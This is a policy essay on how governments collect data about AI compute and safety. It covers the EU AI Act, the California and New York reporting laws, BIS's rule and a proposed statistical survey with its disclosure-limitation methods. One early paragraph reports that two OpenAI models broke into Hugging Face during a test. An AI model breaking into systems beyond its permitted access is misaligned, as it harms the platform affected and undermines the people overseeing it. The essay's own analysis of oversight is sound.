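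The available information about the AI Office's work since August covers the questions it has asked, not the notifications it has received. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Some developers had to explain their security, their outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name them, though a senior commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

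In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from a Chinese business outlet, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped get the Act passed, thought the office was too passive and complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The office could not yet issue fines, so the episode is not a fair test of its new powers. Still, a notification about a model's size would not have alerted anyone to the break-in.

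### What states collect

California and New York require reports from the largest developers, and both mainly want to know about safety.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office is to publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, the closest any of these schemes comes to producing statistics. Because there are few developers and may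 be few incidents, the office may find it hard to publish much detail without identifying individual developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration could at least give the state a reliable list of companies, which EU officials never had for data centers.

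These duties may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and the Justice Department to consider challenging them. Shapiro's *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) lists reporting duties on developers among the categories under review. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), while Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would override only weaker ones.

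| Scheme | Who receives the reports | What they may do with them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey and proposed rule, 2024 (ended) | BIS, a regulator of exports | Use them in defense planning and policy toward a company | No planned statistics |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, a regulator | Investigate, order changes, fine | A list of models |
| California | The emergency services office | Pass them to other state and federal officials | An annual anonymized summary |
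| New York, from 2027 | The financial regulator | Oversee developers, with fines available to the state | An annual report |
| Federal incident demand, October 2026 | Officials led by the intelligence director | Work with law enforcement | What companies choose to publish, under White House pressure |

### Was the legal authority sound?

Critics doubted from the start that the Defense Production Act could support reports about AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden's order was driven by worries about broad "societal harms", such as discrimination and lost jobs, while its reporting duties rested on a Cold War law about national defense. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also examined the scope of the Act and the constitutional questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the critics some support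 when it announced the rule, saying the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds more like the purpose of a safety regulator than of a study of what industry can produce.

BIS replied that the armed forces already depend on AI, which manufacturers use in aircraft, missile launchers and signal-intelligence equipment. It said the government therefore needs to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether the models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The government also needs to prepare for enemies who use such models.

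The reply works well for questions about the number of companies and the location of clusters, which resemble the questions BIS has asked other industries about their factories. It is less convincing for a test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen, though the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and Congress gave the President wide discretion to decide what information is necessary. BIS also planned to rely on its existing OMB approval for industry surveys. Companies can safely ignore a survey that lacks approval, and a developer could have argued that a quarterly duty without an end date was a new survey that needed its own.

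Trump revoked the order before any court considered this. The miners' lawyers raised a similar objection to EIA's questions about machines, and no court ruled on that either. A statute that named compute and training runs would remove the doubt.

### Burden and leaks

The reporting burden is the weakest of the objections. BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company is about a fifth of one employee's time, and BIS described all the likely respondents as well-resourced technology companies. After the first survey, they would only have had to report changes. EIA's estimate for the miners was far too low, and BIS's could have been too, but even ten times as many hours would cost little compared with the computers. The burden would be heavier for a startup that crossed the threshold with rented chips. BIS admitted that the number of companies above the threshold would grow, although it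 said that raising the thresholds could limit this.

Leaks are a more serious worry. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for suggestions on how to collect and store it, so it evidently had no finished plan for protecting a file that would have listed the country's largest AI clusters, their locations and their developers' security measures. It wanted companies to send the first notice by email. That notice could be brief, and BIS would have prescribed a separate method for the detailed answers, but even knowing that a company will start a very large run within six months would help a competitor.

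Penalties for leaking do not stop foreign hackers, who can steal from a government only what it has collected. The EU's short notification therefore exposes less information to theft than BIS's open-ended questions. It also gives the Commission less detail, so the Commission must ask each company separately when it needs more.

### Compute as a measure of danger

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds. The case against them is fairly strong, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold might therefore miss a dangerous model or include a harmless one.

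A fixed number also loses its meaning as chips improve. The run with 10,000 chips was at a quarter of the American threshold. If new chips were four times as fast, the same number of them would cross it in the same 60 days:

4 × 2.6 × 10^25 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

If its threshold stayed fixed, a rule written for a handful of leading companies would gradually cover ordinary ones. Officials can raise the threshold, as both Biden's order and the EU's Act allow, but they would then stop receiving reports on models that were alarming a few years earlier and are no safer now.

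Supporters generally defend compute thresholds as a way to choose which developers to question, not as a measure of danger. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and officials can check the figure against chips and electricity use. BIS would have used its threshold this way and looked for danger in the red-team results. The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a company can contest the classification of a model above it. Lower thresholds for biological models cover one known case that the general threshold would miss.

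Others would add a second measure. Anthropic's framework would cover a company that trains very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. This would exempt a university, but also a small company with a dangerous model. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its basic models over time and suggested it as a gauge of progress, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is a more direct measure of ability than compute, but a developer can only measure it after training the model, and figures from different companies are comparable only if they use the same text.

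The objection matters most where a threshold triggers a regulator's attention or a legal duty. It matters less to officials who only want to know how much compute the industry has and how quickly it is growing, because they are measuring compute itself. They have to decide how many small respondents a threshold can leave out before the total is wrong, as EIA already does for coal mines and oil refineries.

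## How a statistical survey of AI compute could work

Several researchers and advocacy groups have proposed that governments collect data on AI. Most want officials to act on what companies report, so their plans resemble the regulators' schemes more than a statistical survey. None of the proposals would have a statistical agency require companies to report their compute and training runs while promising to use the answers only for statistics.

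### Who has proposed official data on AI

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early, broad proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They pointed out that governments manage the economy with measures such as inflation, but learn about AI mostly by convening experts occasionally. They wanted permanent teams inside government to track deployed systems, research progress, and which organizations control the main inputs to AI, including compute. Companies would not have to hand over any information. Officials would estimate compute from research papers, and would learn no more about a commercial product than an ordinary customer could.

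That method works only if companies publish the facts, and many do not. ARI cites a 2024 study of 13 large data center operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to use the measurements to test whether products comply with regulations, a use that a CIPSEA pledge would rule out.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mandatory registry of advanced AI models. Developers would register each model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. An entry would include the compute used in training and later refinement, the number and type of chips, the security measures and the results of safety tests. A developer that did not register would pay a fine based on a percentage of its annual turnover, and other companies would have to check that a model was registered before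 using it. The proposal's examples are the US registers of drugs and nuclear materials and the EU's register of chemicals, all of which support regulation. Because developers would have to register only the models they release, a model kept for their own research could stay off the register.

Two proposals would use a statistical agency to measure AI's energy use rather than its compute. Jhaveri and Palat (2025), in *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, would start with six months of voluntary reporting and then have Congress make it mandatory. They suggest a "Form EIA-AI-01", modeled on the form that power plants file with EIA. It might cover data centers with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment, and developers that train models above some amount of compute. ARI wants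 Congress to order a mandatory EIA survey in which AI data centers would report training and inference separately. EIA would anonymize and combine the answers before publishing them. As a precedent, ARI cites the shortage of oil data that led Congress to create EIA.

Official statisticians have started to measure AI in dollars and jobs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which calculates US GDP, said in June that it would publish experimental statistics this year on how much AI production adds to the economy, including data center construction and algorithm development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* contains draft questions on AI spending, including the compute costs of companies' internal models, for an existing business survey. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposed an index of AI use that would combine surveys with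 usage data from AI providers. According to FedScoop, a Senate bill would have the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau assemble data on AI and the workforce.

Spending is a poor substitute for measuring compute because the amount of compute a dollar buys changes. If a company spent the same amount on chips in each of two years, but the second year's chips provided twice as much compute per dollar, its spending would stay flat while the compute it bought doubled.

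### An example survey

The design below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It borrows its parts from the agencies described in earlier sections.

A company would have to answer if it met either of two thresholds, counting its subsidiaries:

- It owned or rented AI chips with a combined peak speed of at least 10^19 operations a second. This is about 10,000 of the chips used in earlier examples, which would draw about 17.5 megawatts.
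- It carried out a training run of at least 10^25 operations during the year.

Both thresholds are a tenth of those in Biden's order. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the order's thresholds, so the lower ones might cover a few dozen. Companies that sell AI chips would file a separate short form listing their sales.

A threshold based on training alone would miss too much. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below such a threshold: refining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model the developer already has, or letting a model compute for much longer on each question. Ansari suggests that the last method might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. The extra computing happens while people use the model, so the survey has to cover use (inference) as well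 as training. ARI cites a projection that inference could take more than half of all AI compute by 2030, but notes that companies have released little data to check it against.

Companies would answer twelve questions:

| | Question | Outside record for checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which subsidiaries own, rent or use AI chips? | Company registers |
| 2 | How many chips of each model did you own at the end of the year? | Chip suppliers' sales |
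| 3 | How many did you buy, sell and retire during the year? | Chip suppliers' sales |
| 4 | How many chip-hours did you rent from each provider? | Providers' answers to question 5 |
| 5 | How many chip-hours did you rent out to each large customer? | Customers' answers to question 4 |
| 6 | How much electricity did your AI sites use, including power generated on site? | Utilities' sales |
| 7 | How many chip-hours went to training? | None |
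| 8 | How many went to running models for customers? | None |
| 9 | How many went to running models inside the company? | None |
| 10 | How many operations did your largest training run take, at each stage? | An upper limit calculated from question 7 |
| 11 | How many runs did you complete in each size band? | The same upper limit |
| 12 | How many chips have you ordered for the next 12 months? | Chip suppliers' orders |

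A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The agency would ask companies for their chip-hours by chip model and convert them into operations itself, because companies might otherwise calculate the same work differently. This would also avoid a general performance score like the EU's, which does not suit AI chips.

Regulators want test results, details of security measures and the addresses of clusters, but the form leaves these out because the agency would not need them to calculate totals.

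Companies would file the full form once a year and update questions 2, 4 and 5 every quarter, the most frequent schedule that OMB normally allows. Every few years, the agency would send a short form to a sample of smaller companies to estimate how much compute the thresholds leave out.

The survey would need its own statute that named chips and training runs, because the 1974 energy law may not cover them. The statute would place the answers under CIPSEA and repeat the 1962 wording that protects the copies companies keep. Congress could also base fines on turnover, as the registry proposal does. EIA's maximum fine for one missing form is about $4.8 million a year, while a fine of 1 percent of turnover would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $200 million.

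Congress would also have to choose an agency to run the survey. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2024) counted 16 recognized statistical agencies and units, and about 100 other statistical programs that support other parts of government. The Census Bureau would be a reasonable choice because it already surveys businesses and the 1962 protection already covers its reports. EIA knows more about electricity, but it has collected data from both refiners and miners that other agencies could use against them.

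### The p-percent rule

The survey would cover few companies, and a handful of them would hold most of the chips, so the agency could collect good data and still be unable to publish a total without revealing individual companies' holdings.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), written by a group of US government statisticians, explains how agencies decide. One common test is the p-percent rule, which the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis use. Statisticians assume that every company can already guess a rival's answer to within 100 percent, so it knows only that the answer lies somewhere between zero and twice the true figure. After publication, nobody should be able to estimate any company's answer to within p percent. The agency chooses p. It withholds a total if:

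total − largest answer − second-largest answer < p% × largest answer

Suppose company A reports holding 600,000 chips, B reports 350,000 and C reports 50,000, for a total of 1 million, and p is 15. Subtracting A's and B's chips from the total leaves 50,000. That is less than 15 percent of A's figure, which is 90,000, so the agency withholds the total.

B could subtract its own 35 from the total and learn that A and C together hold 65. If B guesses that C holds between 0 and 10, it can infer that A holds between 55 and 65, which is within 5, or about 8 percent, of A's true figure of 60. The test focuses on the second-largest company because it can subtract more than any other rival and has the least left to guess. Protecting the largest company from the second-largest therefore protects the smaller ones too.

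Now suppose that five companies report 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5. The total is again 100, but the three smallest answers add up to 30, far more than 6.75, which is 15 percent of the largest answer. The second-largest company can work out only that the largest holds somewhere between 15 and 75, so the agency can publish the total.

The number of companies therefore matters less than how unequal they are in size. A total for three companies of similar size would pass the test, although the agency would always withhold a total with only one or two respondents. With p at 15, it would also have to withhold any total if the largest company accounted for more than 87 percent of it, or the two largest for more than 93 percent.

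AI companies probably know more about each other than the rule allows for, because analysts study satellite images, financial reports and chip shipments. EIA uses a variant, the pq rule, that accounts for such knowledge. If rivals could already estimate the three smallest companies' combined holdings to within 20 percent, the second company would be unsure about only 6 of the 30. That is less than the required 6.75, so the agency would have to withhold a total that it could publish without this adjustment.

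Companies can also pool what they know. If the second, third and fourth companies in the example shared their answers, they would have to guess only the smallest company's answer and could estimate the largest company's to within 5, or 11 percent. The committee's formula accounts for such coalitions. In AI, cloud providers already know how much compute they rent to developers, so an agency would have good reason to assume that some respondents could combine their figures.

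### How a subtotal undoes the protection

A total that passes the test can still reveal what one company has if the agency publishes other figures beside it. Suppose four of the five companies own their data centers and the smallest rents all its chips. The four owners have 45, 25, 15 and 10, for a subtotal of 95. That subtotal passes, since 25 remains after removing the two largest. But if the agency publishes both the subtotal and the overall total of 100, anyone can subtract to find that the smallest company has 5.

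The agency would have to withhold the subtotal, the total, or both. This is complementary suppression, which means hiding a harmless figure to protect a sensitive one. It becomes harder as tables grow. If the agency published chips by model and by type of company, it would need to hide at least two figures in any row or column that contained a hidden one. Even that might not be enough, because a reader could treat the table as a set of equations and calculate the highest and lowest possible value of each hidden figure. The Census Bureau has used software for this kind of check since the 1970s.

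Agencies also keep the value of p secret. If a reader calculates that a hidden total lies between 80 and 120, and knows that the agency protects each total by exactly 20 percent in either direction, the reader can work out that the total is 100.

Quarterly updates create the same problem. If one company crossed the threshold in a quarter when the others' holdings barely changed, the rise in the total would be close to the newcomer's holdings. The agency could add newcomers once a year, when several might join together, but the quarterly figures would then omit them for months.

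### Publishing something useful anyway

The agency would have several options if its respondents looked like A, B and C:

| Method | What readers would see instead of the withheld 100 | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 100 | Nothing, if the right companies agree |
| Delay | 100, several years later | Current figures |
| Range | 80 to 120 | Changes within the range |
| Index | 100 in the first year, then growth from there | The number of chips |
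| Random noise | A figure between 90 and 110 | Accuracy |
| Counts | Two companies with more than 200,000 chips | Most of the detail |

The simplest option is to ask for consent to publish. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that EIA and the Census Bureau ask dominant companies for permission in some surveys, but that the US farm statistics agency does not allow this in its Census of Agriculture. A's consent would not be enough here, because A could subtract its own 60 from the total, guess that C holds between 0 and 10, and estimate B's answer to within 5, or 14 percent, which is still closer than 15 percent. The agency would need B's consent as well, so either company could block the figure.

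Delaying publication helps most with facts that stop being sensitive, such as the size of the training run for a model that has since been released. But B could still work out how many chips A held three years ago, and CIPSEA would still protect A's answer. Publishing such figures would require companies to agree in advance that their protection expired after a fixed time, or Congress to set the date.

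Ranges give stronger protection. If the agency published a range of 80 to 120, B would learn only that A and C together held between 45 and 85. The agency would have to set its ranges before seeing any answers, because a range centered on the true total would reveal it. However, the industry could grow by half, from 80 to 120, without changing the published range.

An index may suit AI best, because policymakers often care more about how fast compute is growing than about the number of chips. If the total rose from 100 to 180, the agency would publish only the 80 percent increase, so B would have no total from which to subtract its own chips. But if the true total for any one year became public, readers could calculate the total for every other year. The index would also mostly follow A, which holds 60 percent of the chips, so A might object that the index revealed its growth rate.

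Noise works well when there are hundreds of respondents, because random errors cancel out, but with only three respondents they may not. If the agency moved each answer up or down by 10 percent before adding them, the published total could be wrong by the full 10 percent.

An agency that combined these methods might report, to use invented figures, that capacity had grown 80 percent in a year, that 30 to 40 percent of chip-hours had gone to training, and that companies had completed between 10 and 15 runs above 10^26 operations. Official statistics of this kind would be new. They would show whether growth was speeding up and whether computing was shifting from training to use, without revealing which company was ahead.

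### Checking the answers

According to ARI, researchers who lack company data estimate data centers' electricity use in two main ways. They add up the chips and their power needs, or they divide up electricity totals. An agency with both kinds of data could compare the two estimates, much as EIA balances the supply and use of oil.

It would begin with the chips. Each company's figures should balance:

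chips at the start of the year + bought − sold − retired = chips at the end

A company that starts the year with 80,000 chips, buys 45,000, sells 5,000 and retires 10,000 should end it with 110,000. If suppliers reported selling it 60,000, the agency would ask about the other 15,000. They might have been in transit on December 31, or in the hands of a subsidiary that the company forgot to list. Sales records would be less help with companies that design their own chips. The agency would need reports from the factories that make those chips, some of which are abroad and beyond the reach of a US survey.

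Electricity use gives a rough second check on a company's survey answers. With the figures used earlier, 100,000 chips running all year would draw about 175 megawatts and use 1.5 TWh. If a company reported that many chips and its sites used 1.1 TWh, its answers would be plausible, since some chips are always idle. If its sites used 2.3 TWh, the extra electricity could run another 50,000 chips. The company might have left those chips out of its answers, or the sites might also house ordinary servers.

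Utility records would miss power that a company generates itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* describes how xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. Outsiders found out only because civil society groups paid for flights over the site. Question 6 therefore covers on-site generation. The agency would also need legal access to EIA's company-level data. CIPSEA allows only designated agencies to exchange business data, so the statute should name both agencies.

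Cloud records are the strongest check on companies that rent. Ansari describes earlier work arguing that cloud providers could act as record-keepers and verifiers for AI governance. Suppose a developer reported renting 200 million chip-hours and its provider reported supplying 260 million. The missing 60 million would be enough for a large training run:

60 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.5 × 10^15 operations a second ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

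The agency would ask both companies to explain the discrepancy. The most likely cause is a mistake, perhaps the developer leaving out a subsidiary. A developer that wanted to hide the run would have to persuade its provider to file a matching false return. Providers would be reluctant to do this, but one that owned part of the developer might have more reason to.

### What the survey could not do

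These checks work on totals but are much weaker for individual runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips spends 40 percent of its 876 million annual chip-hours on training, or about 350 million. A single run using all of them would take about 6 × 10^26 operations, so the agency would know that a reported run of 10^27 was impossible. But if the company reported its largest run as 10^26 when it was really 3 × 10^26, the totals would still balance, because the extra chip-hours could have gone to hundreds of small experiments. The agency would need the company's own logs to detect the error.

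A company that owned its chips and data centers would therefore need only one false answer to hide a run, or two if it also changed the count in question 11. Most companies would probably not risk prosecution to falsify a confidential statistic, but a company might if it feared that a regulator would stop what it was hiding.

The survey could also miss some runs entirely, because foreign companies training abroad and developers below both thresholds would have no duty to answer. Even honest answers could come late. A company that began a run in February 2028 would not report its size until the annual return in early 2029.

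Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how AI systems use compute after training. Some commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a determined state that ran the system itself. It would be unreasonable to expect more from a survey, which depends on what people choose to report, when several of those methods collect records directly from computers.

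Compute figures also would not show when a model had become dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents as well as hardware stockpiles. It acknowledges that existing tests often miss important capabilities. A survey could measure the stockpiles, but if a statistical agency tried to collect evidence of dangerous capabilities, officials would need to act on that evidence after the agency had promised that they could not.

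### A separate channel for the regulator

The confidentiality pledge would stop statisticians from reporting a suspicious run, so Congress could leave the survey unchanged and give a regulator its own reporting rules and powers.

| | Statistical survey | Regulator's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much compute does the industry have, and how does it use it? | Is this company operating safely and legally? |
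| Reports | Chips, chip-hours, sizes of runs | Notice of large runs, test results, incidents |
| Timing | Yearly, with quarterly updates | Before a large run, and within days of an incident |
| Use of one company's answers | Statistics only | Inspections, orders, fines |
| Who has to report | Enough companies for an accurate total | Companies that might cause serious harm |

Some facts, such as the size of the largest run, would appear in both the survey and the reports to the regulator. Companies would complain about reporting them twice, and OMB would ask whether one form could replace the other. The two agencies should at least use the same definitions, so that a developer calculates each number only once. The regulator could also pass its reports to the statisticians, though not the reverse, because the pledge restricts only what the statisticians may release.

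Published statistics might still help the regulator. Suppose developers had notified it of nine runs above 10^26 operations, and the statistical agency published a range of 12 to 15. The regulator would know that some companies had not notified it, without learning which, and could use its own powers to find out. Publishing an exact count would be risky, because if the regulator had heard from every large developer except one, a difference of a single run would identify that company and break the agency's pledge. Companies might also anticipate such comparisons and understate their runs to both the regulator and the agency.

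Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government could set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. This risk is higher than usual for a statistical agency that cannot share company-level data. Regularly consulting officials about which statistics to publish would help, since they could ask for separate figures for training and inference before the agency designed its tables.

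The regulator alone might be enough if three or four companies held nearly all the compute, because a separate survey would then give the public little more than an index, which the regulator could publish itself. The survey would be worth its cost only if it covered the smaller companies and everyday uses of models that a safety regulator had no reason to ask about. A statistical agency would also be more likely to keep the same questions for decades, because its figures are useful only if users can compare them from year to year.

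### The risk of one store of secrets

The survey file would show how many chips each major company held, how many it had ordered, and how it divided them between training and customer use. Investors could trade on it, and rivals and foreign governments would want it. McKernon and colleagues warn that competing states have strong incentives to steal sensitive information about AI models. They recommend that a registry stay confidential and collect only necessary data.

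Collecting less data is the most reliable protection, so the example form leaves out addresses, security measures and test results. The agency could also store companies' names separately from their answers and keep the files off the internet. These steps would protect companies less than usual, because anyone who knew the industry could recognize the largest company from its number of chips.

Splitting the data between a statistical agency and a regulator would give thieves two targets, and both agencies would hold some of the same facts. But a thief who broke into only one would not get both the regulator's test results and the statistical agency's records of every company's orders and rental contracts. If Congress gave all the data to one agency to avoid duplication, a single breach could expose how much compute each developer had, what its models could do and how well it guarded them.

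The checks create a risk, because staff have to bring chip sales, electricity use and cloud records together to compare them. Once the agency had settled any differences, it could delete the customer-by-customer rental figures and keep only each company's totals. Of all the data in the file, companies would probably least want to leave a list of who rents from whom in a government database for ten years.
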